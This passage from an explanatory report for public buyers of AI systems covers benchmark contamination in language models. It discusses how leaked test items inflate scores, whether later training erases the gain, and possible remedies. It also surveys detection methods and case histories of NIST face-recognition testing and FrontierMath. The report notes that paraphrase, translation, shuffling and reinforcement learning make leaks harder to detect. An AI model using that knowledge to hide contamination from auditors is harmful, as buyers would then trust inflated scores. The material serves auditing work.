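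The effect was smaller on MBPP. Exact copies added 17 points on the half the model had trained on and 9 on the other half, while reworded copies added 2 and 7 points, respectively. In a more realistic experiment, where duplicates made up 4 in every 10,000 training items, scores on unseen MuSR items rose by 10 to 11 points in three models. Text that was only on a similar topic had almost no effect.

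These results have some weaknesses. The team's search found no MuSR duplicates in Olmo 3's data, so the rate of 4 in 10,000 can't reflect real exposure to MuSR. Olmo 3 also scored near chance on the related benchmark, so that benchmark was a poor test of wider improvement. The fine-tuning data included worked reasoning from a stronger model, which may account for some of the gain.

Two of the pre-training studies suggest the opposite. The *Hubble* models that trained on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, failed to answer the originals. In the study by Schaeffer and colleagues, rewording the problems or changing the numbers lowered contaminated models' scores to the level of clean models. Singh and Spiesberger's team instead fine-tuned on the test items, which may explain the difference, although the models and tests also varied.

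A sharp drop in the score on reworded items is therefore good evidence that the model is reciting answers from its training data. A steady score is much weaker evidence that the model never trained on the test items, especially if the vendor has fine-tuned it on appeals similar to those in the test.

### Whether later training removes the gain

Enough further pre-training on new text can remove most or all of the score gain from training on test items, but the light updates that vendors usually make between releases probably can't. Some kinds of later training can restore a gain that has faded.

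Bordt and colleagues measured how the advantage from seeing test questions in training fades as training continues. They inserted benchmark questions early in the training of a 124-million-parameter model, then continued with new text. After about 12.5 billion more tokens, five times the usual amount for a model of that size, even questions that had appeared 144 times gave no measurable advantage. When the team instead kept repeating the same 100 million tokens, the advantage stopped shrinking before it disappeared.

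The effect faded less in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), a later study on the same topic. Including 144 copies still had a statistically significant effect after a similar amount of further training, though differences between the groups of questions may account for some of that effect.

Bordt and colleagues also tried this on OLMo-7B, an earlier open model. They inserted four copies of four benchmarks partway through its training, which raised accuracy by an average of 17 points. After another 13% of the remaining training time, 87% of the gain had disappeared. The model was no longer measurably different from the original on two of the benchmarks and kept about 2 points on the other two. A 1-billion-weight version lost its gain at the same rate once the team adjusted for size, which suggests that a model with six times as many weights needs about six times as much new text to lose the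 gain.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If the learning rate is γ and the decay setting is λ, the share of an earlier update that survives T further steps is about

(1 − γλ)^T.

With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, plausible values for pre-training, about 5% survives after 100,000 steps. A light fine-tuning run might take 1,000 steps with γ = 0.00001 and leave 99.9%. In the experiments, the advantage faded faster than this formula predicts, probably because new updates also overwrite old ones. But the formula shows why a vendor can't assume that a quarterly fine-tune has removed the effect of a leak.

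The timing of the leak also matters. In the *Hubble* experiments, a 1-billion-parameter model showed no memorization of items it had seen only in the first quarter of pre-training. It memorized items seen only in the last quarter more strongly than items spread throughout pre-training. Fine-tuning comes later still, so test items that leak into a fine-tuning set have little training after them to dilute their effect.

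The advantage a model gains from training on test items can seem to disappear, then return during post-training. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* inserted five copies of a mathematics test and a programming test near the start of an additional 25-billion-token training run for four models with 0.5 billion to 4 billion weights. By the end of the run, the contaminated models scored about the same as matching models trained without the test items.

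Each pair then went through post-training, either fine-tuning on worked examples or reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and training strengthens whatever produced correct answers. Neither kind included any test items. Afterwards, the contaminated models led by more than 2 points in all but one case, and by as much as 4. The study's error bars reflect the limited number of test questions but not variation between training runs.

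Both methods brought back the contaminated models' lead, but after fine-tuning it appeared only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, the contaminated models also did somewhat better on similar tests that hadn't leaked, so part of their lead reflected real ability.

Fine-tuning can also have the opposite effect. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on practice problems from the same source as the test. Models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test got better at predicting its solutions, but those that had seen more got worse, apparently because the new training overwrote what they had memorized. The two studies may disagree because Schaeffer's models had at most 344 million weights and saw the test items during pre-training.

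When test questions leak into fine-tuning, later reinforcement learning reduces the gain in scores but does not remove it. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on leaked test questions, and it scored an average of 8.8 points higher than an otherwise identical model trained without them. After both models went through the same reinforcement learning, with no test questions included, the lead was still 5.0 points. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the lead fell from 7.4 points to 6.3. The traces an outsider might use to detect the leak faded much more than the lead did.

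### How a leak reaches the next model

Replacing the model doesn't necessarily end the problem. A vendor that reuses its fine-tuning set will expose the next model to the same leaked appeals, at the stage of training when the model is most likely to retain them.

A leak can also pass through distillation, even when the new model never trains on the test items. *Data Laundering* (2024) demonstrated this by training a "teacher" model on two benchmarks and then a "student" model to imitate it on other datasets, including medical exam questions. The student could then score higher on the original benchmarks. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) found that knowledge of the test can pass to a student even through unrelated text, such as sequences of numbers. The amount depends on whether the student learns only from the teacher's written output or also from the probabilities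 the teacher gives to each possible next token.

To trace such a leak, an evaluator would need to know which models served as teachers and what they had trained on.

### What a vendor can offer after a leak

If the vendor admits that 120 of the agency's appeals got into its fine-tuning set, it could try to make the model unlearn them, go back to a version from before the leak, or help the evaluator correct the score.

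Unlearning means further training meant to remove the effect of particular items. Recent work suggests that this is at least partly possible, although the Business Software Alliance told GSA that it isn't technically feasible. Sun, Zhan and Gales (2026), in *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination*, trained models with 3 billion weights on half of a benchmark and then tried to make them answer as a clean model would. Their method trains several contaminated models on the same data in different orders. If the models give the right answer a high probability, but one that varies a lot from model to model, they have probably memorized the item, and the method lowers that probability.

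This brought the models' answers closer to those of a clean model than paraphrasing the questions or shuffling the answer choices did, and it had little effect on questions that hadn't leaked. Sun and colleagues checked the result item by item because a repaired model can match a clean one's overall accuracy while getting different questions right. So a vendor's report that the score has dropped back to 70% would not prove that the unlearning had worked.

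The method is poorly suited to a private test because it requires the answer key for every item, including those that never leaked. To use it, the agency would have to give the vendor all 1,000 appeals with their rulings, so even if the model improved, the test would no longer be held out.

Going back to an earlier version of the model is more reliable, provided that version predates the leak. No published experiment appears to have tried this as a remedy, but it should restore a model that never trained on the items, like the clean models in the matched experiments. This is easiest when all of the vendor's fine-tuning is in an adapter, because the vendor can discard the adapter, remove the appeals from the fine-tuning set and train a new adapter.

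If the leak happened during an upstream developer's pre-training, the last clean version of the model may be months old and belong to a company that has no contract with the agency. The vendor also has to find every copy of the leaked test items, including reworded ones that standard filters miss, and avoid training on the outputs of a contaminated model.

The third option corrects the model's score without changing the model. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposed that developers plant a few known test items in the training data. After training, the evaluator compares how well the model predicts the planted items with how well it predicts some items it hasn't seen. The evaluator uses this comparison to estimate the probability that any other item leaked, and a second model helps estimate whether the first would have answered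 that item correctly without the leak.

Suppose the appeals model correctly answers an item that has a 90% probability of having leaked, and that the model would have had a 50% chance of answering correctly without the leak. The corrected score counts the item as 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55 of a correct answer.

The team tested this on the 8-billion-parameter *Hubble* models, using simulated tests of 500 MMLU questions, 30% of which had leaked into the training data. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, measured against the score of the matching model trained without the leaked questions.

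| Leaked questions | Error without correction | Error with correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random, 1 copy each | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies each | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies each | 13.1 | 1.8 |
| Easy ones, 64 or 256 copies each | 0.5 | 11.2 |
| Hard ones, 64 or 256 copies each | 29.2 | 15.4 |

The correction works very well when a random selection of items has leaked many times. When only hard items leaked, the corrected score is off by 15 points, and when only easy items leaked, the correction makes a nearly accurate score much worse. An evaluator who doesn't know which items leaked can't easily tell which case applies. The experiment covered only exact copies of test items.

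A vendor can offer this remedy only if someone planted the items before training. This may take little effort, since ten planted examples were enough to calibrate the leak estimate, and ordinary Wikipedia passages worked almost as well as test questions. The second estimate, of what the model would have answered anyway, needs several hundred unleaked questions. Correcting the score also doesn't improve the model, so an agency that learns the true accuracy is 70% still has a system that should have failed.

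### From small open models to large commercial ones

The largest model in these experiments has 31 billion weights, and most are far smaller. Developers of leading commercial models usually don't publish the number of weights or let anyone train a matching model with test items added to its training data. Applying the results to those models therefore requires extrapolation, and the trends in the experiments conflict.

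Larger models memorize from fewer copies, but they also train on more text, which dilutes each copy. Many smaller models now train on ten or more times the 20 tokens per weight that the rule of thumb suggests, so they have plenty of time to forget test items leaked early in training. The largest models may be less protected. Llama 3 405B, one of the largest open models for which these details are public, trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, or about 37 per weight. Bordt and colleagues estimated from its training settings that it had probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data. Forgetting is less certain for the remaining 90%, and the estimate comes from the weight-decay formula rather than an experiment with deliberately leaked test items.

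If the relationship between the two OLMo models holds at that size, Llama 3 405B would need nearly 60 times as much new text as OLMo-7B to lose the same share of its score gain from leaked test items. Two models are weak evidence for that prediction, but they give no reason to expect a large model to forget leaked items quickly.

A leak also can't raise a more capable model's score as much, because the model would get more of the items right anyway. Even if every item leaks, a model with 95% true accuracy can gain at most 5 percentage points, while the appeals model, at 70%, could gain up to 30.

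Based on these experiments, a commercial model is likely to gain more from repeated and recent exposure to test items than from one early copy, and an acquirer should be especially suspicious of leaks into fine-tuning data. But an acquirer can't use these results to work out how many points to subtract from a particular vendor's score.

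## How well contamination can be detected

An agency may be able to show that test data leaked even if it can't work out how much the leak raised a score. The methods available to the evaluator depend on whether the vendor supplies the training data, the probabilities that the model assigns to words, or only the model's answers. For some methods, the evaluator can reliably calculate the false-positive rate, which is how often the method flags a clean model by mistake. Nearly all of these methods rely on a random choice that the agency made before sharing the test, such as shuffling the items or adding a random number to each.

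### Searching the training data

An evaluator who has the training data can search it for the test items, usually by looking for a run of consecutive words from each one. The length of the run affects how many matches turn up. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) searched the training corpus of OLMo 2, an open model, for passages from 500 competition mathematics problems. A 15-word passage turned up for 53% of the problems long enough to contain one, and a 25-word passage for 35%. Short runs produce more chance matches, especially in appeals, which share a lot of standard legal wording. Researchers have not settled on a length. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) notes that two well-known corpus analyses chose different lengths and cleaned the text differently, so their results aren't directly comparable.

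A genuine match between test text and training data can occur without showing that the test leaked. The reading test SQuAD takes its passages from Wikipedia, so a search will find them in any training set that includes Wikipedia, as Oren, Meister and colleagues point out in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023). For the appeals agency, a match with the tribunal's published ruling would be evidence of derivative contamination, while a match with the agency's own summary of the case would point to a leak.

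Near-duplicate search can find copies that have small edits. A common technique, MinHash, reduces each document to a short numerical signature based on its phrases, so documents that share most of their phrases have similar signatures. In the survey *Beyond the Black Box*, Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) report that faster software has cut the time needed to search very large datasets this way from weeks to hours. They also describe evidence that models can piece together memorized text from partly overlapping passages, which a search for exact copies would miss.

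Spiesberger's team found that such searches miss most paraphrased items. They can also miss translated items, because a search for a question's English wording would find nothing in an Arabic translation. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four models on Arabic translations of MMLU questions and then tested them in English. Accuracy rose in all four models, from 57.7% to 69.0% in the largest.

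The evaluator should search the training data for test items itself, because giving the vendor a list of search terms would reveal the test. The evaluator also needs all the training files, including the training data of any model that the vendor distilled.

### Membership inference

A vendor that refuses to hand over training data may still agree to supply token probabilities. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An evaluator who has the weights can compute these probabilities for any text. An evaluator with hosted access can get them too, if the host returns probabilities for text the evaluator supplies. Training raises the probability of the training text, so a test item with unusually high probability may have been in the training data. Membership inference uses such evidence to judge whether the model was trained on a particular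 text.

One widely used score, Min-K%, averages the log probabilities of an item's least likely tokens, such as the bottom 20%. A memorized text should contain fewer surprising words than the few usually found in an unseen text. Researchers grade these scores by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen training item scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

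Methods for detecting whether a text was in a model's pre-training data perform close to guessing. Braun describes a 2024 study in which Duan and colleagues tested several detection scores on Pythia, a family of open models, and found them barely better than chance. The models had been trained on most of the text only about once, and near-duplicates made it harder to separate training text from other text. Some methods had appeared to work much better, but Das and colleagues traced much of that success to a flawed comparison. The training texts were older than the others, so a classifier could tell them apart by topic and style without using the model.

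An agency can avoid this mistake by choosing its comparison items at random. It might collect 2,000 appeals, randomly select 1,000 for the test, and keep the rest in a reserve that nobody outside sees. If the model is clean, its scores on the two halves should differ only by chance, and the evaluator can calculate how large that difference is likely to be. This works for almost any score, including ordinary accuracy. With hosted access, though, the host sees the reserve as soon as the evaluator uses it.

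Membership inference does better on fine-tuning data. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on data that included 64 mathematics problems, then tested how well Min-K%, a membership inference method, could distinguish them from 64 unseen problems. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.68 after one pass through the data and to 0.92 after two.

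Even 0.92 leaves many errors on individual items. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, a cutoff that wrongly flags 5% of clean items catches about 62% of leaked ones. In the agency's test, that cutoff would flag 74 of the 120 leaked appeals and 44 clean ones. Dropping every flagged item would still leave 46 leaked appeals in the test.

### How large a leak an audit can find

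Weak evidence from single items can add up over a whole test. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) work out how large a leak an audit can find. Suppose that leaked items score, on average, e standard deviations higher than clean ones. An audit of m items with a 5% false-positive rate has about an 80% chance of detecting a leak if the leaked share is at least

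2.49 / (e√m).

If the evaluator compares 1,000 test items with a reserve of 1,000, the reserve adds its own random error, so m is effectively 500. Shihab and colleagues measured the effect of different kinds of exposure by giving a model with 160 million weights four copies of each leaked item and comparing it with a matching clean model. They repeated this over five training runs. The last column of the table applies the formula to the appeals test.

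| What the model trained on | Average separation (e) | Leaked appeals needed, out of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact text | 1.01 | 110 |
| Paraphrase | 0.70 | 159 |
| Same words in scrambled order | 0.44 | 253 |
| Answers without the questions | about 0 | Not detectable |

These figures come from one small model and are probably optimistic. When the researchers used the formula to plan much smaller audits, all nine fell short of the predicted 80%. Detection is much harder for text seen once in pre-training. An AUROC of 0.52 corresponds to an e of about 0.07, for which the formula gives a share above 100%, so the audit would probably miss a leak of the entire test.

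### A trial on 25 models

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) compares three methods that pool evidence across a dataset. LLM Dataset Inference combines several membership scores and compares the suspect items with unseen reference items. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference does the same with artificial reference text when no unseen items exist. CoDeC shows the model another item from the same dataset and checks whether its confidence falls. A fall suggests contamination, because an example normally helps with unfamiliar material.

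The detection methods gave the right answer in 201 of 335 trials (60%). The table covers two groups of models whose training data the researchers knew.

| Method | Pythia: training sets caught | Pythia: unseen sets wrongly flagged | OLMo 2: training sets caught | OLMo 2: unseen sets wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM Dataset Inference | 12 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 3 of 3 | 6 of 15 |
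| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 0 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| CoDeC | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 15, with 3 more uncertain |

LLM Dataset Inference did well on Pythia, where the suspect and reference items came from the same source. On OLMo 2, it flagged the training questions of two benchmarks at all three model sizes, although the developer had not trained on them. This was probably because those questions differ in style or difficulty from the test questions used as the reference. A random reserve would prevent this error but not missed contamination. The same method failed to detect the training questions of one medical exam in any of the seven medical models.

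Post-Hoc Dataset Inference had too little text to generate a convincing reference set. CoDeC flagged everything on Pythia, so its perfect detection rate there doesn't show that it can tell contaminated data from clean data.

### The ordering test

Oren and colleagues developed a test that needs no reference items. Benchmarks often enter training data as a single file with the items in a fixed order, and a model that trained on the file may have picked up which item follows which. For the appeals agency, the test would work like this:

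1. Before anyone outside sees the test, the agency shuffles the 1,000 appeals and records the order.
2. After delivery, the evaluator joins the appeals into one long text in the recorded order and adds up the log probabilities that the model gives to its tokens.
3. The evaluator repeats this for m new random orders and counts how many of them, b, get a higher total than the recorded order.
4. The p-value is (b + 1) / (m + 1).

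The null hypothesis is that the model's training was independent of the test. If so, the recorded order is another random shuffle, equally likely to take any rank among the m + 1 orders. With 999 new shuffles, it has a 5% chance of ranking in the top 50, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.05 or less. This holds regardless of the model's size or the items' difficulty and wording. Most other methods lack this guarantee because they depend on knowing how a clean model would have scored on the same items.

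With m random orders, the p-value can't fall below 1/(m + 1), so very strong evidence takes a lot of computing. A faster version splits the items into groups, such as 50 groups of 20. In each group, it compares the log probability of the recorded order with the average over random orders, then applies a t-test to the 50 differences. This version can produce very small p-values, but its false-positive guarantee is only approximate.

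To test the method, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text that included ten test sets, most with about 1,000 items. The faster version of the method missed all three sets that appeared once but detected all seven that appeared ten or more times, with p-values of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or less. A further experiment found that the detection threshold was around four copies.

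The ordering test works only if the items entered training together and in the recorded order. If the vendor trained on the agency's support ticket as one document, the order of the 120 appeals in it might be detectable. If the engineers turned each appeal into a separate training example and shuffled them, the test would detect nothing. The recorded order also has to be random. Appeals sorted by date might be more predictable than shuffled ones even to a clean model, and the guarantee would then fail.

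Evaluators also need to count how many tests they run. On public models and benchmarks, the ordering test gave one p-value of 0.001 among 38 results. Oren and colleagues treated it as borderline. If all 38 results were clean, there would still be a nearly 4% chance of at least one p-value that low.

### Probes of internal activations

An evaluator with access to the weights can also examine activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Text from the training data might produce a pattern in these activations that a simple classifier, called a probe, could learn to recognize.

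Braun's protocol looks for such a pattern while correcting for ordinary differences between two sets of text. It failed to detect contamination in models deliberately trained on test items. One result initially looked significant (p = 0.0075), but the p-value rose to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for uncertainty in the correction. Detecting contamination this way is not currently a good reason for an acquirer to seek access to a model's weights, though there are other good reasons.

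### When only the outputs are available

An evaluator that sees only a model's answers can test for contamination by showing the model the beginning of an item and checking whether it completes the rest word for word. Anand tried this on seven open models with 60 problems from mathematics contests held in 2025 and 2026. No model reproduced the rest of a problem exactly after seeing the first 60%. When shown the first 80%, the models did so 8.6% of the time, often because little remained except a stock phrase such as "Find m+n." The rate was 6.2% even on the 2026 problems, which are newer than all seven models. Anand recommends showing at most 60% of an item and leaving at least 15 words to complete.

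Completion tests also miss leaks. Wu and colleagues found earlier that one mathematics model completed 54.6% of a benchmark's problems exactly. A later model, which its developer made by fine-tuning the first on another model's outputs, completed only 2.6%. The later model may still have benefited from exposure to the problems despite losing the ability to recite them, though nobody has shown this.

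In a related method, testers hide one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to fill it in. Abbas and colleagues tried this method and a refined version of Min-K% on the models that had trained on translated questions. Neither gave a consistent signal on the English MMLU questions, even though the models' scores on them had risen.

An evaluator can look for contamination without asking the model to recite anything, by testing it on the original items and on new ones and checking whether its score drops. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which accuracy fell by up to 13% when researchers replaced a public set of school mathematics problems with a private set written to match it. A drop could also occur because the new items are harder. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) raises this problem about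 ConStat, a statistical method that compares scores in this way and needs a reference test that both sides can accept.

A random reserve meets that requirement, but small leaks are still hard to detect. In the appeals example, the model's expected score is 73.6% on the test and 70% on the reserve. With 1,000 items in each, a comparison with a 5% false-positive rate would detect the leak only about 56% of the time. Reworded versions of the same appeals would allow a more sensitive comparison, but a model fine-tuned on leaked items may do just as well on the reworded versions.

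### Marks placed in advance

Detection becomes much easier if the agency marks the items before it releases them. The simplest mark is a canary string, a random sequence that exists nowhere else. Benchmark publishers often put one in each file so that developers can filter the file out of their training data. If a model can produce the string anyway, it has almost certainly learned from a copy.

The chance of a false alarm is easy to calculate, because a clean model can only guess. If a mark has d random digits, N guesses will include a correct one with probability at most

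N × 10⁻ᵈ.

Suppose the agency gives every appeal a random 12-digit file number. The evaluator shows the model each of the 1,000 appeals without its number and asks it 100 times for the number. A clean model's chance of getting even one of these 100,000 guesses right is at most 1 in 10 million. With six-digit numbers, the chance could be as high as 10%. The digits have to be truly random, since a model could work out a file number built from a date and an office code.

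A model may have trained on the appeals without being able to recite their numbers. Oren and colleagues cite earlier research in which tests of memorization began to work when the training data contained 10 to 30 copies of a text. An evaluator with access to token probabilities can use a more sensitive test that compares the probability of each real number with those of 999 random numbers the agency never used. A clean model will give the real number the highest probability only about once in 1,000 tries.

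The agency can also mark the test data through its wording. It writes two equally natural versions of each appeal, flips a coin to decide which one goes into the test, and keeps the other secret. A model that has not seen the test should give the test version the higher probability on about 500 of the 1,000 appeals, and has less than a 5% chance of reaching 527. If 120 appeals leak and the model gives the test version the higher probability on 80% of them, the expected count is 536, and an evaluator using 527 as the threshold would detect the leak about 73% of the time.

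Good records make this test far more powerful. If the agency knows which 120 appeals were in the support ticket, the evaluator can check only those. The expected count is then 96 out of 120, and the chance of a clean model reaching that count is less than one in a billion.

The coin flips make these odds reliable. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) proposed a similar test that compares a public rewording of a dataset with private ones and assumes that a clean model finds them equally predictable on average. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) found that this assumption doesn't always hold. On MMLU, without a step that limits extreme values, the test's false-positive rate reached 15.8% when it should have been 5%.

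A watermark is spread through the whole text. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025), a language model rephrases each question, favoring "green" tokens chosen by a secret key. In one rephrased science question, 73% of the tokens were green. A model that trained on the questions should predict more green tokens than expected by chance, and the method converts the excess into a p-value.

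A vendor that paraphrases or translates its training data may remove these marks, intentionally or not. Al-Lawati and colleagues note that such simple operations can remove changes embedded in a text while keeping its meaning.

Marks can also help trace a leak. If the agency puts different file numbers in the copies that go to the evaluator, the vendor's help desk and the host, and the model later outputs one of those numbers, the agency can tell which copy leaked.

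### Reinforcement learning leaves fainter traces

Most contamination detection methods look for text that the model predicts unusually well. Pre-training and ordinary fine-tuning have this effect because they train the model to predict the text token by token. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own solutions, so it can get better at a leaked problem without learning to predict the official solution.

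Dai and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning on 640 problems, including 64 test items. Afterward, the detection method Min-K% still did no better than chance at identifying the leaked items (AUROC 0.50), but the model's accuracy rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on those items and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on 64 unseen ones. With so few items, the size of the gap in accuracy between leaked and unseen items is very uncertain, and more than half of its growth came from the fall on unseen items.

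Reinforcement learning can also hide an earlier leak, so an evaluator would have a better chance of detecting it in a copy of the model saved just before that stage. Leaks in a final round of fine-tuning on worked reasoning are hard to find too. Most of the ten methods that Wang and colleagues tried performed close to chance on these leaks.

Reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of solutions a model produces, especially on problems it trained on. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this narrowing to detect contamination in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*. Their method, Self-Critique, asks the model to solve a problem, then solve it a different way, and compares how the model's uncertainty changes from token to token in the two answers. If the patterns are very similar, the model may have settled on one solution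 during training. Self-Critique improved AUROC by up to 30% where existing methods were close to guessing. However, it needs token probabilities, and models can also settle on one solution to a problem they have never seen.

### What a result can prove

| Method | What the vendor supplies | What it can catch | False-positive guarantee | Known failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text search | Training data | Exact and lightly edited copies | None, but people can inspect each match | Paraphrase, translation, missing files |
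| Membership inference | Token probabilities | Text the model learned to predict, mainly in fine-tuning | Only with a random reserve | Near chance on pre-training data; weak after reinforcement learning |
| Ordering test | Token probabilities | Many items that leaked together | Yes, if the order was random | Single copies; items shuffled in training |
| Activation probes | Weights | Unclear | None that has held up on real models | No detection of known leaks |
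| Self-Critique | Token probabilities | Items in reinforcement learning | None | Narrow solutions to clean problems |
| Completion | Outputs | Word-for-word memorization | None | Predictable endings; distilled models |
| Score comparison | Outputs | Any leak that raises the score | Only with a random reserve | Small leaks |
| Random numbers | Outputs | Copies that keep the number | Yes, set by the number of digits | Items seen only a few times; stripped numbers |
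| Secret versions and watermarks | Token probabilities | Copies that keep the wording | Yes, if the choice of wording was random | Paraphrase, translation |

In a contract dispute, the weight of a positive result depends heavily on the false-positive rate. Suppose one model in ten is contaminated, and a method flags 80% of those but also 5% of clean models. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 80 contaminated ones and 45 clean ones, so more than a third of the accusations would be false. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would flag about one clean model. The parties should also fix the method and the cutoff before anyone runs the test, because an evaluator that tries twenty unrelated methods at 5% each has a 64% chance of flagging a clean model at least once.

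If a model without network access recites a random 12-digit file number, it almost certainly either trained on a marked copy or learned from another model that did. But the result doesn't show who leaked the copy, and it may have been the agency's own staff. It also doesn't show how much the score rose or whether the vendor meant to cheat. If the contract gives the agency a remedy only for deliberate training on test items, the agency may not win its case even if detection is perfect.

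A negative result proves much less. Shihab and colleagues argue that it can't be interpreted without knowing how large a leak the audit could have found. For the appeals test, a useful report might state that the audit had an 80% chance of detecting 110 leaked appeals if the model had trained on four exact copies of each. A negative result would then be some evidence against a large leak of exact copies, but almost none against a leak of translated appeals. It would also apply only to the version of the model tested. As *EvalSafetyGap* points out, detection methods can find past contamination but can't certify that a test will stay clean. Each retraining therefore calls for a new audit.

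Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open records of the training data are still the most reliable basis for claiming that a test is clean. A search of the complete training files that finds no test items nearly proves that they contain no exact copies, but the agency must be able to show that the files are complete.

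## What has happened to private tests in use

Vendors rarely hand over complete training files, so evaluators have mostly tried to protect their tests by keeping them secret. Some have done this for years with commercial systems. Their tests are closer to the conditions of a real purchase than the experiments with planted items, but the results are harder to interpret because nobody controlled what the models were trained on. A model that scores lower on private items than on public ones may have trained on the public items, or the private items may be harder.

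### Face recognition software on government computers

NIST tests face recognition software on photographs that the developers never see. The software must either decide whether two photographs show the same person (1:1) or search a large collection for a match (1:N). Patrick Grother, one of the NIST scientists in charge, told Route Fifty in *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) that hidden images are the "gold standard" because they reduce "the opportunities to cheat."

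The developer does most of the preparation. In the test described in NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*, a company signs an agreement, fits its software to a published interface, runs it through a validation package, encrypts the result and sends NIST a download link. NIST then runs the software on the validation images too. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) explains that this step only confirms that the software gives the same outputs at NIST as at the developer's office. The validation images may not resemble the test images, so a developer can't learn much from them.

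To protect the images during the test, NIST bars the software from adapting to any data it receives and from contacting any server. If NIST catches an organization's software trying to open a connection, it will stop all of that organization's tests and delete all of its test reports.

NIST also limits how much developers can learn from their results. A developer may submit new software only once every four calendar months, partly to slow down tuning to the test data. *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a NIST page last updated in April 2025, still includes this limit. Even so, a developer can get three sets of results a year on much the same images, and NIST reports error rates separately for different image types and population groups. Under the theory of adaptive reuse, that is a lot of feedback, although the very large number of images makes them harder to overfit.

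NIST's reporting rules prevent a developer from publishing only its best result, which Chatbot Arena allowed. The *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* rules out anonymous entries and commits NIST to publishing every result under the developer's name. A developer can withdraw without leaving a record only before NIST receives its software. In return, NIST promises to use the software only for the agreed test and to correct errors in earlier runs, and not to share it without written permission.

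Biometric Update, a trade publication, reports that a NIST evaluation is often a basic expectation in public and private contracts, and that some require one. New participants in NIST's 1:N test must now first meet a minimum standard in 1:1 matching, according to Singal (2026) in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*.

The software a company submits to NIST may not be the software it sells, though. The NIST agreement doesn't require a submission to be in commercial use or even commercially available, so a company could submit a slow, accurate research version and sell customers a faster one. A buyer needs its own proof that the software it is buying is the software NIST tested.

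The design also can't show what data the developer used to train the software. A developer with access to a large collection of police photographs could train on images very like NIST's, or even on other photographs of the same people, without seeing a test image. That training may help a police force that buys the software, because its own photographs look much the same. But the test results would mislead a buyer with a different use, such as matching selfies to identity cards.

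### Why the same design is harder for large hosted models

Developers submit face recognition software to NIST as a standalone package, but a large language model needs far more equipment to run. In a model with 405 billion weights stored at two bytes each, the weights alone take up 810 gigabytes, so the model has to be spread over many specialized processors. Its owner is also likely to consider the weights too valuable to send by download link.

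The product may not fit in a package. An appeals system might combine a language model with a legal search engine, a filter for unsafe answers and a store of earlier cases, all on the vendor's computers. The search engine and possibly the rest wouldn't work under NIST's ban on network connections, so the evaluator would get an uncontaminated score for a different system from the one the agency is buying.

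NIST's validation step is hard to copy too. It requires identical inputs to produce identical outputs, but many hosted models generate text partly at random and may answer the same question differently. A difference in outputs therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the host has changed the model. Grother and colleagues explain that a face recognition product normally stays fixed until the customer upgrades it. The host of a language model, however, can change it overnight without sending the customer anything.

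### FrontierMath: a private test that one developer could read

The FrontierMath benchmark shows how ownership terms can weaken a test even when it never leaks to the public. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, announced the benchmark of original mathematics problems in November 2024. Many of the problems would take a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch AI kept most of the problems private, and many people assumed that no AI company could see them.

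On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2% on Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, up from about 2% for earlier models. OpenAI's funding of the benchmark became public the same day. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had received many of the problems and solutions before the announcement. The mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed confidentiality agreements, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work.

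In January 2025, Epoch AI set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It had the statements and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. The agreement let Epoch AI tell the contributing mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, but it had not done so consistently.

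The 50-problem set was still unfinished at that point, so no one could have used it to check the o3 score in December. OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Even if it kept that promise, it could have used the problems to choose between versions of a model, which is a form of adaptive reuse.

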